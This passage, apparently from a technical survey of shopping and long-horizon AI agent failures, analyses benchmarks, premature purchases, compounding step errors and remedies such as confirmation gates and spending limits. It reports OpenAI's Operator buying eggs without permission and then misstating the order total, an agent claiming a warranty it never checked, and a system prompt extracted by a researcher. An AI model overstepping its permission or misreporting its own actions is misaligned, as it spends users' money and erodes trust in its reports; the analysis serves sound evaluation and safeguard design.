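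| Browser Use | 36.0% | 34.3% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (30 requests) | 60.0% | 46.2% | 58.8% | 30.0% |

SeeAct found a product with the right attributes about half the time but met the whole request only about one time in ten. A user who checked only the brand and colour would have greatly overestimated its reliability. GPT-4o judged the first three agents in the table. Its decisions matched a person's 80% to 86% of the time in a sample of 50 runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

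In the trajectories, agents repeatedly typed filtering and sorting terms into the search box, which brought up irrelevant products. One agent needed cameras priced between 100 and 300 dollars but couldn't drag the price slider, so it clicked the "Go" button beside the slider without changing the range. Another opened a product, found that it lacked the one-year warranty the user wanted, and kept scrolling down the same page instead of returning to the results.

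SeeAct, WebVoyager and Browser Use all ran on GPT-4o in this test, and newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes. *WebFovea* (2026) reports the best result across several runs for each of 100 tasks on live sites. About 55 results were correct. Most of the rest had an outdated or differently defined reference answer (13) or a site that the team couldn't reach (16). Only 3 involved a wrong path or decision, and about 4 involved a control, chart or embedded page that the agent couldn't handle. The paper doesn't count filter errors separately, but few of the remaining failures can be filter errors. However, taking the best of several runs hides errors that an agent makes only some of the time.

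### WebChoreArena: the right page but the wrong answer

*WebChoreArena* (Miyai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 532 tedious tasks for four of WebArena's simulated sites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum and a site for code projects. Many tasks require the agent to collect facts from several pages and then count, compare or average them. GPT-5 solved 48.3% of the tasks with the BrowserGym scaffold, close to the 50.2% that students achieved on a sample. With AgentOccam, a scaffold that lets the model branch and prune its plans, it solved 45.1%. AgentOccam did better than BrowserGym in the shop but worse on the administration pages, so planning commands gave no consistent advantage.

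Miyai and colleagues also recorded whether the BrowserGym agents reached the page they needed.

| Model | Shop: reached the page | Shop: solved | Administration: reached the page | Administration: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 4.3% | 65.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 43.6% | 73.5% | 61.4% |

In the shop, a state check that tested only whether the agent had reached the right page would have passed about as often for GPT-4o as for GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved ten times as many tasks.

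Some of GPT-5's failures were search errors:

| Task | What GPT-5 did |
|---|---|
| Find the highest-rated home audio product between $1,000 and $4,999.99 | Answered without looking at all the necessary pages |
| Compare the average prices of the ten most recently updated products in two groups | Failed to sort by date of update |
| Average the ratings of all products with "bra" in their names | Filtered a general list of reviews instead of opening the report by product |
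| Find a project's most active contributor in 2021 and 2022 | Ignored the dates |

Miyai and colleagues write that the agent often forgot to sort by date and neglected price filters, but they give examples without counting each type of failure. In the home audio task, missed pages are hard to notice because the agent can always name the highest-rated product it has seen, even if a higher-rated one is on the next page.

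One ambiguous task in the original WebArena asks for the highest-rated product under 20 dollars. The official answer is that the site can't sort by rating, so an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating was marked as failing. Miyai and colleagues wrote their own tasks to avoid such ambiguity.

### AgenticShop: searching the open web

An agent that searches across many shops has no single set of filters to use. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 350 such tasks. It used real Amazon purchases and reviews to build shopper profiles, each with a checklist of about 20 preferences covering brand, price, reviews, functions, looks and terms of purchase. The systems returned links to products, and GPT-5-mini judged how many checklist items each product met.

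No system met more than 38% of the checklist in any scenario. Bad links partly explain these low scores. Between 25% and 59% of attempts failed because a link was invalid or didn't lead to a product. When Kim and colleagues counted only cases with valid links, SeeAct's score on requests with an exact product title rose from 37.1% to 44.1%.

SeeAct found a product of the right brand and type 88% of the time when the request gave the exact title, 48% when it gave a list of features, and 28% when it gave only a brand and category. SeeAct's checklist score barely changed (37.1%, 36.3% and 34.9%), so a better query helped it find the named product but did little to meet the shopper's other preferences.

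Price was a weak point for most systems. In 65% to 74% of the failures on price items, the recommended product was over budget. Kim and colleagues suggest that prices differ between versions of a product, and that agents struggle to add shipping and taxes.

Their review of the logs found several other problems in web agents, for which they give examples but no frequencies:

- Agents joined many attributes into one complicated query, which brought back inconsistent results.
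- They stopped at a page of listings, although their instructions were to return individual products.
- They read the price of another product shown nearby instead of the one they had opened.
- They noticed that a product was over budget or couldn't be delivered, but gave up without trying another shop.

### What could prevent these errors

One remedy is to read back the active filters after setting them and compare them with the request:

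```python
wanted = {"age": "8", "max_price": 40}
assert agent.active_filters() == wanted
assert all(item.price <= 40 for item in agent.results())
```

This would catch the price slider that never moved and many of Operator's wrong ranges. It wouldn't catch the filter for green, because the agent set that filter as it intended. Operator rechecks requirements and corrects missing or wrong filters. This may have helped it get the best score in its test, though it differs from the other agents in many other ways. Filters were still its largest source of errors.

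Widening the search can recover items that a filter removed. DeepShop's agents rarely did this, even after a very specific query had failed. An empty results page is an obvious reason to widen the search, but in the jacket example the agent would need to widen it when none of the products shown passes an item check.

The jacket example also shows what widening costs. Suppose one product fits, it is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, and item checks are always right. Without the colour filter, the agent opens an average of 11.5 of the 22 jackets. With the filter, it opens an average of 3.5 of the six if the right one is among them. If the filter has removed it, the agent opens all six and then an average of 8.5 of the other 16. If the filter removes the right jacket one time in ten, the average is

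$$0.9 \times 3.5 + 0.1 \times (6 + 8.5) = 4.6$$

Filtering first and widening later therefore takes less than half as many item checks as never using the filter, and it still always finds the jacket. This result depends on accurate item checks, because an agent that accepts a sewn-on hood will stop at one of the six and never widen its search.

The planner can help by separating requirements that a filter can handle from those that need the product page.

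| Requirement | How to narrow the results | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Rain jacket for a child | Query | Title and description |
| Age 8 | Filter | Size menu |
| Under $40 | Filter | Price after choosing the colour and size |
| Green | Filter, to remove if nothing fits | Colour menu |
| Detachable hood | None | Description |

Lyu and colleagues' results support this split, since the deep research systems had trouble with filter requirements that they could confirm only on product pages. ADaPT's prompts already treat searching, shortlisting, matching a product to the request and buying as separate skills. But none of these studies tests the split on its own or measures how much reading back filters or widening a query would help.

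All three remedies use up steps, and DeepShop limited its agents to 15. If opening a product and returning to the results takes two steps, an agent could check at most seven jackets, enough to reject the six green ones and check one more.

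## Premature purchases

A commit action is one that the agent can't undo within the task, such as clicking "Buy" in WebShop. It is a premature commit if the agent takes it before gathering the evidence to justify it. The definition depends on what the agent knew, not on the result, so even a correct purchase can be premature. In these made-up cases, the product should be an unscented hand lotion in a 6.76 fl oz bottle.

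| What the user asked for | What the agent does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the lotion | Buys the right lotion without opening the size menu and gets a small bottle | Premature commit |
| Buy the lotion | Does the same, but the default size happens to be 6.76 fl oz | Premature commit, although the purchase is right |
| Buy the lotion | Reads every detail but takes "lightly fragranced" to mean unscented | Wrong judgement after a full check |
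| Buy the lotion | Checks every result, but a wrong filter has removed the right lotion, so it buys the closest match | Search error |
| Find out what the lotion costs | Checks everything and buys the right bottle | Purchase without permission |

Errors can also combine, as when an agent buys something it has no permission to buy and hasn't checked the price.

### Why replanning can't repair a purchase

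In WebShop, checks are useful only before the agent buys an item. A later check can show that the agent bought the wrong size, but no later subtask can undo the purchase. By contrast, an agent that opens the wrong drawer can replan and look elsewhere.

How sure the agent should be depends on what a wrong purchase costs. Let *p* be the probability that the product meets every requirement, given what the agent has seen. Count a right purchase as 1, no purchase as 0 and a wrong purchase as −*L*. Buying is then better than giving up when

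$$p-(1-p)L>0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong purchase is three times as bad as a right one is good, the agent should be more than 75% sure. Now suppose one more check, at a cost of *c*, would settle whether the product fits. The check is worth making when

$$c<\min\big(p,\,(1-p)L\big)$$

For an agent that is 90% sure, with *L* = 3, that check is worth up to 0.3. These formulas leave out the chance of finding a better product afterwards, which makes checking even more valuable.

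### How partial credit rewards buying anything

WebShop gives partial credit, so a wrong purchase usually scores more than no purchase. The 2023 tests of ADaPT show how much this can distort a comparison. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, since a success scores 100.

| Agent, 100 requests | Task score | Success | Average score of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that buys the first product | 58.3 | 24% | 45 |
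| ReAct | 42.1 | 29% | 18 |
| Plan written once | 27.7 | 17% | 13 |
| ADaPT | 60.0 | 44% | 29 |

ReAct satisfied more requests than the simple program but got a much lower task score, because the program always bought something and ReAct often didn't. A shopper would probably still prefer ReAct, which also spent less money on wrong orders.

The success rate gives zero both to an agent that buys the wrong shoes and to one that reports finding nothing suitable, although only the first has spent the user's money. A score that subtracted points for each wrong purchase would distinguish the two.

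### Premature purchases in WebShop

HiPlan, which adds milestones and step-by-step hints, succeeded on 40% of 200 WebShop requests with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 8% for ReAct. Some of its remaining failures were premature purchases. When one request specified 6.76 fl oz, the agent found a suitable product but bought the default variant without choosing a size. In other cases, Li and colleagues found that the agent skipped the product's description and features and bought something that lacked a required property, such as a lace closure or water resistance. An agent also ignored a correct item in the first search results and settled for a worse one.

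These errors happened even though the plan covered the missing steps. HiPlan's prompt for writing hints lists five phases: search, browse, evaluate the product, select its options, and buy. The prompt also allows the agent to take the phases out of order if necessary, and no code stops the agent from going straight to the purchase.

ReAct's average reward with Llama was 0.09 and its success rate was 0.08, so its failed attempts must have earned almost no reward. This suggests that most of them ended without a purchase. With better guidance, the agent bought more often, and some of the extra purchases were premature.

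*Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the failures of a newer agent. The agent uses GPT-4.1-mini and a library of written lessons from earlier attempts, and has 15 steps per request. It failed 62 of 100 requests in one round.

| Type of failure | Share of the 62 failures |
|---|---|
| Broadly the right product, with some requirements unmet | 50% |
| Ran out of steps | 27% |
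| Wrong kind of product | 15% |
| Right category, but few requirements met | 8% |

In the largest group, the agent typically chose the wrong size, colour or quantity. These figures don't show how many of the purchases were premature, because an agent that never opened the size menu and one that misread it can both buy the same wrong size. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the agent saw before it bought.

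### WebStep: recording what the agent saw

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a benchmark that keeps such a record. It has 1,800 tasks on ten simulated websites, including a shop, a food delivery service, an accommodation site and an email service. The agent clicks and types on ordinary-looking pages, while a program behind each page tracks the site's state and translates the clicks into actions such as "open product" or "add to cart".

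The state consists of the agent's position on the site, including any search terms and filters, and the facts the site has revealed so far about each item. The same action in the same state always has the same result, which makes runs by different agents comparable.

Each task has exactly one right item. Most tasks also have decoys that look identical to it in a list of results, so an agent that picks from the list has to guess. The decoys differ only in details on their own pages, such as the seller or the delivery terms.

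In WebStep, "commit" means whatever action completes the task. This may be a booking, or something a real user could undo, such as starring an email or putting a product in the cart. The benchmark therefore measures whether agents have enough evidence before they act, and only some of its tasks involve an irreversible step.

Chung and colleagues split success into how often an agent found the target and how often it completed the task after finding it. They counted the target as found if the last item page the agent opened before its first commit was the right one. All six agents worked from screenshots and had up to 50 turns per task. The Claude agent also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

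| Agent | Found the target | Finished, once found | Overall success | Relevant facts seen before committing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% | 96.3% |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.7% | 96.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3% | 86.7% | 58.2% | 89.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% | 80.3% |
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% | 76.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% | 79.5% |

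Finding the target was the larger problem for all six agents. The Claude agent failed to find it in 9.0% of tasks and found it but didn't finish in another 5.7%. Decoys made the search harder, especially for the weaker agents. When tasks had three decoys instead of one, the share of targets found fell from 98.7% to 89.8% for Claude, from 78.2% to 51.4% for Qwen and from 64.1% to 32.8% for Fara.

On the shop site, by contrast, the Claude agent found the right product in 98.9% of tasks but finished only 83.7% of those, and the OpenAI agent's figures were 95.6% and 82.6%. Results on the food delivery site were similar. Strong agents therefore failed on these two sites mostly after reaching the right product, when they still had to choose options, manage the cart and check out. Some failures at this stage are mechanical. In two tasks on other sites, Fara reached the right page but clicked beside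 a small button.

None of the six agents had a separate planner, so a plan-then-execute scaffold did not cause these failures.

### Comparing runs at their last shared state

Chung and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of the same task to locate the decisive mistake. They looked for the last state that both runs had visited and compared what each did next. If the failed run committed and the successful run did something else, they called the failed run's action a premature commit. The rest of the successful run shows what the failed one skipped.

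One task was to find a women's dress with a two-year warranty and add it to the cart. UI-TARS opened the first dress and added it without scrolling down to the warranty, though its written reasoning included the claim that the dress had one. The successful run in this table is invented.

| Step | Failed run (UI-TARS) | Successful run (made up) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for women's dresses | The same |
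| 2 | Opens the first dress | The same: the last shared state |
| 3 | Adds it to the cart | Reads that the warranty is one year and goes back |
| 4 | – | Opens the second dress, which has a two-year warranty |
| 5 | – | Adds it to the cart |

The failed run did not return to the results or open a second product page. Opening items and moving between pages were the actions that all the agents in the study skipped most often before a premature commit. Searches made up only 1–3% of the skipped actions for the OpenAI and Claude agents, but 10–16% for the three smallest agents. The stronger agents usually searched when they needed to, but sometimes acted before reading enough of what they found.

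These percentages measure what agents skipped when they committed too early, not how often they did so. The method also counts every remaining step in the successful run as one the failed run should have included, although successful runs contain unnecessary steps too. The record of facts seen probably overstates what the agent saw, because it includes the attributes displayed on any page the agent opens. An agent that never scrolls down to the warranty may still count as having seen it.

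### Waiting too long, and stopping for safety

A delayed commit is the opposite error. The successful run finishes at the last state the two runs share, while the failed run continues. The OpenAI agent's extra actions were mostly opening more items (64%) or searching again (32%). For GUI-Owl and Fara, 48% of the extra actions were moves between pages.

Whether another check is thorough or wasteful depends on the request. In one WebStep task, UI-TARS had to add the camping product that weighed 0.3 pounds. It opened a sleeping bag of that weight, then opened two lanterns weighing 2.5 and 3.8 pounds, and went back to buy the sleeping bag. Chung and colleagues present this run as a good example, but the agent needed only the first page because the request described a single product. If the request had been for the lightest product, the agent would have needed all three pages.

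When a shopping task has a step limit, an agent that delays may never buy anything. This happened in about 17 of the 62 failures that Zhu and colleagues counted, typically because the agent kept searching and clicking. Hesitation didn't cause all of these failures. In one task, to buy yellow pillow covers, four cut-down versions of the agent found the right product page but opened its "Features" tab, where the purchase button doesn't work. They clicked "Buy Now" repeatedly until their 15 steps ran out. The full version had a stored lesson about going back to the main product page, and it bought the covers in nine steps.

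Fara is trained to stop when a task requires personal or payment details. When asked to book the cheapest condo in Seattle with a pool for three guests, it found the right listing and stopped at the "Confirm and pay" page. An ordinary success rate counts this as a failure, although the user might want the agent to stop there.

Chung and colleagues therefore count a run as a success if the agent reached the right item with enough information to act, even if it never made the final click. This makes the comparison fairer to cautious agents but raises the reported success rates. On the accommodation site, Fara has a success rate of 31.1%, yet only 6% of its runs ended with the action that completes the task. The rule also credits agents that stopped short through clumsiness rather than caution, so the results are a poor guide to how many bookings a user would get.

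### OpenAI's Operator and the eggs

In February 2025, Operator, a deployed OpenAI agent that controls its own web browser, bought eggs that its user had only asked it to find. The user, columnist Geoffrey Fowler, had asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged it in to grocery delivery services that had his credit cards on file.

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) reports that Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19, and a tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. It reported the order afterwards and gave the total as $19.68.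 The AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI systems, dates the purchase to 7 February.

Operator's main error was buying without permission, but it also bought prematurely. It was asked for the eggs with the lowest price including delivery, but it had that price wrong by almost twelve dollars. Fowler thinks the checkout page probably hid some of the fees.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published two weeks earlier, already said that the model should ask the user to confirm before it completes a purchase or sends an email. Operator's prompt, which a security researcher had extracted and Willison quotes in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (2025), also told the model to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, including purchases, but not before adding items to a cart. The purchase went through without a confirmation, so nothing outside the model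 can have blocked it. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

The system card shows that OpenAI knew the rule would sometimes fail. On 607 test tasks where the model was supposed to ask, it asked 92% of the time. OpenAI also ran a version without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five, including a wrong item in a food order, were irreversible or possibly severe.

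If missed confirmations were unrelated to mistakes, and users caught every mistake they were shown, those five serious mistakes per 100 requests would fall to 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. OpenAI likewise puts the reduction in risk at about 90%. But a mistake and a missed confirmation can have the same cause. A model that misreads "find" as "buy" makes the wrong purchase, and it may also skip the confirmation because it interprets the request as a final decision to buy.

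### What OpenAI required by July 2025

OpenAI kept the rule when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and then applied it to Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), the agent asks the user before taking actions that affect the outside world. It asked in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, though OpenAI believes flaws in the test made this figure too low. For financial transactions, it asked in 100% of cases. The agent should refuse some tasks even if the user approves them, such as transfers between financial accounts, and it refused 89% of test requests for high-stakes financial actions like these.

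The reliability of the 100% figure depends on the number of test purchases. If the agent asked for confirmation in all 100 tests, the true rate of missed confirmations could still be about 3%. The model's behaviour in a test is also a weaker guarantee than code that blocks payment until the user approves.

### Remedies and their costs

The main remedies work on different cases.

| Case | Checklist in code | User confirmation | $20 spending limit | Right to cancel |
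|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default size instead of 6.76 fl oz | Prevents it | Prevents it if the user notices the size | No help if the lotion is cheap | Helps if someone notices in time |
| Warranty never read | Prevents it if the program can find the warranty on the page | Helps only if the user knows or checks the warranty | No help if the dress is cheap | Helps if someone notices in time |
| Eggs bought without permission | No help unless permission is on the list | Prevents it | Prevents it if the limit applies to the real total | Might have helped, since the card alert came within minutes |
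| Agent never buys | Can make it worse | Can make it worse if the user is away | Can make it worse if the limit is too low | Helps, because buying is less risky |

A scaffold can combine the first three by making the purchase button available only if a function like this returns true:

```python
def may_buy(page, request, user):
    if page.selected("size") != request.size:
        return False
    if page.order_total() > request.limit:
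        return False
    return user.approves(page.order_summary())
```

The quick checks run first, so the agent asks the user only about orders that pass them. Each check uses the page itself rather than the model's account of it. In the egg case, a $20 limit applied to Operator's own figure of $19.68 would have let the order through, and a confirmation request quoting that figure would have shown Fowler the wrong price. A limit set by the card company avoids this problem because it applies to the actual charge.

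A checklist takes few steps when the facts are in menus and totals, but it is harder to write for requirements in free text. A program could require the model to copy the warranty line from the product page, then check that the line is there. This would have stopped UI-TARS. But a program that accepts only "2-year warranty" would reject a dress with a "24-month guarantee", and the agent would keep searching, possibly until it ran out of steps.

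Confirmation takes the user's attention. Let *q* be the chance that an order is wrong, *d* the chance that the user notices, *L* the money lost on a wrong order, and *a* what the interruption costs the user. Asking is worthwhile when

$$q\,d\,L>a$$

If 5% of orders are wrong and the user notices 90% of the mistakes, asking about a $31.43 order saves an average of $1.41. That is worth a few seconds of most people's time, but asking about a $3 order saves only 14 cents. Asking about every order may also lower *d*, because people who approve dozens of correct orders are likely to stop reading them. This favours letting the agent buy without asking below a set price, provided the user has given it permission to buy at all.

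Supervising an agent can take more effort than it saves. Fowler considered Operator's constant pauses for information one of its biggest limitations, and Sherwood News judged that watching the early version would probably take longer than doing the job yourself. OpenAI's "watch mode" requires supervision on sensitive sites, such as email, by pausing the agent whenever the user looks away. It evidently didn't pause Operator on Instacart when Fowler left his desk.

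With a right to cancel, an order is no longer a commit action, because the agent can reverse it. The agent could read the order confirmation, compare it with the request and cancel if they differ, so replanning would work again. However, sellers bear part of the cost, and some goods, such as fresh food, are hard to take back. The right is also useless if nobody notices the mistake in time. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives the hypothetical example of an assistant whose user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user sees the charge too late to get a refund.

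## How errors add up over many steps

A shopping agent can make a mistake when it searches, filters, opens a product, selects a size or pays, and one mistake may be enough to fail the task. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the agent can't repair errors. The agent then completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the agent completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

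Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to calculate how long a task can get before its success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

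Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

### Adding a check and a retry

Now add a state check after every step. It catches a share *c* of the errors, and the agent can undo a caught error and try the step once more. A step succeeds if the first attempt works, or if the check catches a failed attempt and the second one works:

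$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

With *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.8, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time, and all 20 steps succeed about 79% of the time, compared with 36% without checks and retries. Errors the check missed account for 1.0 percentage point of the 1.2% failure rate per step, and failed retries for only 0.2, so a better check helps more than extra retries.

Checks also raise false alarms. Suppose the check rejects a correct step with probability *α*, and the agent then redoes the step and keeps the new result. The formula becomes

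$$p' = p + p(1-p)(c-\alpha)$$

The check now raises the success rate only if *c* is larger than *α*. For example, a check that rejects everything makes the agent do each step twice without raising the success rate.

| Scaffold, with 95% success per attempt | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|
| No check | 36% |
| Check catches 80% of errors, one retry | 79% |
| The same, unlimited retries | 81% |
| Check catches 95% of errors, one retry | 91% |
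| Check catches 80%, with 5% false alarms, one retry | 75% |
| Check catches 80%, with 20% false alarms, one retry | 65% |
| Check catches 80%, one retry except on the last step | 76% |

The last row describes a task that ends with a purchase. If the order is checked before the agent clicks "Buy Now", the agent can still change its choice, and the rate goes back up to 79%.

### Retries that repeat the mistake

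These figures hold only if a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. But an agent that misread the request may misread it again, like the agent that kept planning to find lettuce in a fridge that had none. If a retry works only 30% of the time, success over 20 steps is 46% rather than 79%. If retries never work, the check doesn't raise the success rate at all.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage data analysis. On one group of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's rate of succeeding at least once in three attempts equalled its rate of succeeding all three times. It therefore solved each of those tasks either in all three attempts or in none, so another attempt would not have turned any failure into a success.

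Errors that cluster in certain tasks can also make *p*ⁿ too pessimistic. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 10% of steps in the other half. Its average success per step is 95%, which gives a *p*ⁿ of 36% for 20-step tasks. But it completes 56% of them, because the errors fall on tasks that would probably have failed anyway.

### Harmless errors and failed repairs

Many errors do no lasting damage. In Wen and colleagues' ALFWorld test of rules, the game rejected 21.6% of a GPT-4o agent's actions, yet the agent solved 88% of the games. If every rejected action had made the agent fail the game, it would have solved fewer than 1% of games that took 20 actions. A rejected command usually wastes only one step, and the agent can then try something else.

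But agents don't always repair an error they can see. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. A simulated user answered the agent's questions, and a program checked the final records, including for unrequested changes. They sorted failed attempts by the clearest sign of trouble in the trajectory. In 97.0% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's, that sign was a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup that the agent didn't recover from. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked.

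In these cases the environment had usually already reported a problem, so the agents needed to respond better to the report more than they needed another check. However, the categories describe errors visible in the trajectory, and those errors may not always have caused the failure.

### Early mistakes and looking ahead

Other errors ruin everything that follows. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* tests this with questions that an agent answers by moving through a network of facts. To find a film director's birthplace, for example, it would go from the film to the director and then to the town. The agent gets a part of the network that always contains a route to the answer, so missing facts can't cause a failure. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B.

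The paper compares four ways of choosing a move. The greedy agent takes the move with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight best partial routes but ranks them by the same kind of score. Lookahead tries each move and simulates two steps. The paper's method, FLARE, simulates many routes of up to three steps, has a model score each whole route, and uses the scores to revise its estimate of the first move. It then makes only that move and plans again.

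| | Greedy | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell into a trap at the first move | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

A trap is a move that scores well immediately but leads away from the answer or makes it unreachable. The methods did about equally well when the experimenters forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the forced move was a trap. This is good evidence that the first choice mattered most in this setting. Even FLARE failed about 70% of the time after an error, so it helped more by avoiding early errors than by repairing them.

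The experimental setup limits how far these results apply. The experimenters defined traps partly by their high immediate scores, so it is unsurprising that a greedy agent chose them. Most routes in two of the three question sets have four links or fewer, so the "long" tasks are short for agent tasks. The greedy rule is also only a stand-in for reasoning, since a newer model may account for later consequences in its chain of thought.

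In the paper's test on 200 ALFWorld tasks, where the agent can't see the whole network of states, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 61.3% with ReAct and 77.8% with FLARE, a difference too large to explain easily by chance. A tree search that committed to a whole sequence of actions reached 73.5%. That is only about one standard error below FLARE, so the benefit of replanning after each move is less certain. On the fact-network questions, FLARE's remaining failures were mostly loops and stopping too early.

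### HORIZON: making the same kind of task longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks to see where agents fail. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They either added necessary steps to a task or joined several short tasks. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted more than 700 tasks, which produced over 3,100 trajectories.

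Success fell in all four domains, usually with a sharp drop after a certain length. It fell most steeply with the robot arms. The prediction columns show *p*ⁿ, assuming the four levels contain one, two, three and four equally hard subtasks.

| Level | GPT-5-mini | *p*ⁿ prediction | Claude Sonnet 4 | *p*ⁿ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | – | 96.3% | – |
| 2 | 40.7% | 86% | 25.9% | 93% |
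| 3 | 25.9% | 79% | 11.1% | 89% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 74% | 3.7% | 86% |

Subtasks that work separately can interfere with each other when combined. In one failed run, the plan told an arm to pick up a second cube while its gripper still held the first, a mistake that can't happen in a task with one cube. The agent had to write its whole plan before the arms moved, so it had no chance to notice that the gripper was full. A precondition check for an empty gripper would have caught the problem.

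The sample is small. All eight success rates are multiples of 1/27, so each probably comes from nine tasks run three times. Selection may also exaggerate the drop in success rates on websites and operating systems, because Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved perfectly in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, and a lucky success is less likely to be repeated on a longer version of the task.

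Wang and colleagues also report that planning errors, forgotten constraints and lost information become the dominant kinds of failure as tasks lengthen. In one web task, the agent found the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, but kept leaving the page to look at video games. It reached the 60-step limit without reporting the total.

The evidence for this change is weaker than the evidence that success falls. The paper's main chart sorts failures by domain, not by task length. A language model assigned most of the failure categories, and the team checked its labels against a person's on only 40 trajectories. The model and the person agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84), but two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61). There were seven categories, so the check covered only about six trajectories per category, too few to show how well the model recognises each kind of failure.

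### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Bad planning doesn't cause every failure on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models the complete plan and all the facts they needed. Each model got a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Almost all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. That is an average success rate of at most about 95.5% per turn, close to the example at the start. The models could look up numbers and add pairs of them almost perfectly when they did each task separately. Most of the difficulty came from keeping the total correct while looking up new numbers.

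Accuracy also fell as a run went on, which contradicts the assumption that *p* is constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers. When those answers were all correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Inserting more wrong answers made the models get turn 100 wrong more often, even though the researchers scored only the latest addition. A model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

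Several remedies had different effects:

- Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every previous answer was wrong.
- Showing the model only the latest few turns helped, because the last total contains everything it needs. An agent searching a house would lose its record of where it had looked.
- Telling the model to recheck its total gave mixed results. It helped Gemma 3 models early on but filled their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new errors while checking.
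- Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

Another test gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. On the office tasks that Li and colleagues used, the newer GPT-6 Astra still failed 42% of attempts, though those tasks test planning and asking the user questions as well as execution.

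Adding numbers is a clean test of execution because it has one right plan and one right total, but it omits most of what makes agent tasks hard, such as choosing among actions or recovering from a surprise. Sinha and colleagues also read notes on failed runs from agent benchmarks and estimated that 48% of ALFWorld failures and 33% of WebShop failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because the researchers looked for repeated mistakes, which poor memory or a bad plan can also cause.

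### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that sometimes succeeds may still be unreliable. Two measures separate these abilities. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and passᵏ is the probability that all *k* succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

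An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries (pass@8), but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass⁸). The second figure is the relevant one for a user who needs the same job done correctly every day for eight days.

Researchers estimate passᵏ from *N* recorded attempts, *C* of them successful, by calculating what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains only successes:

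$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

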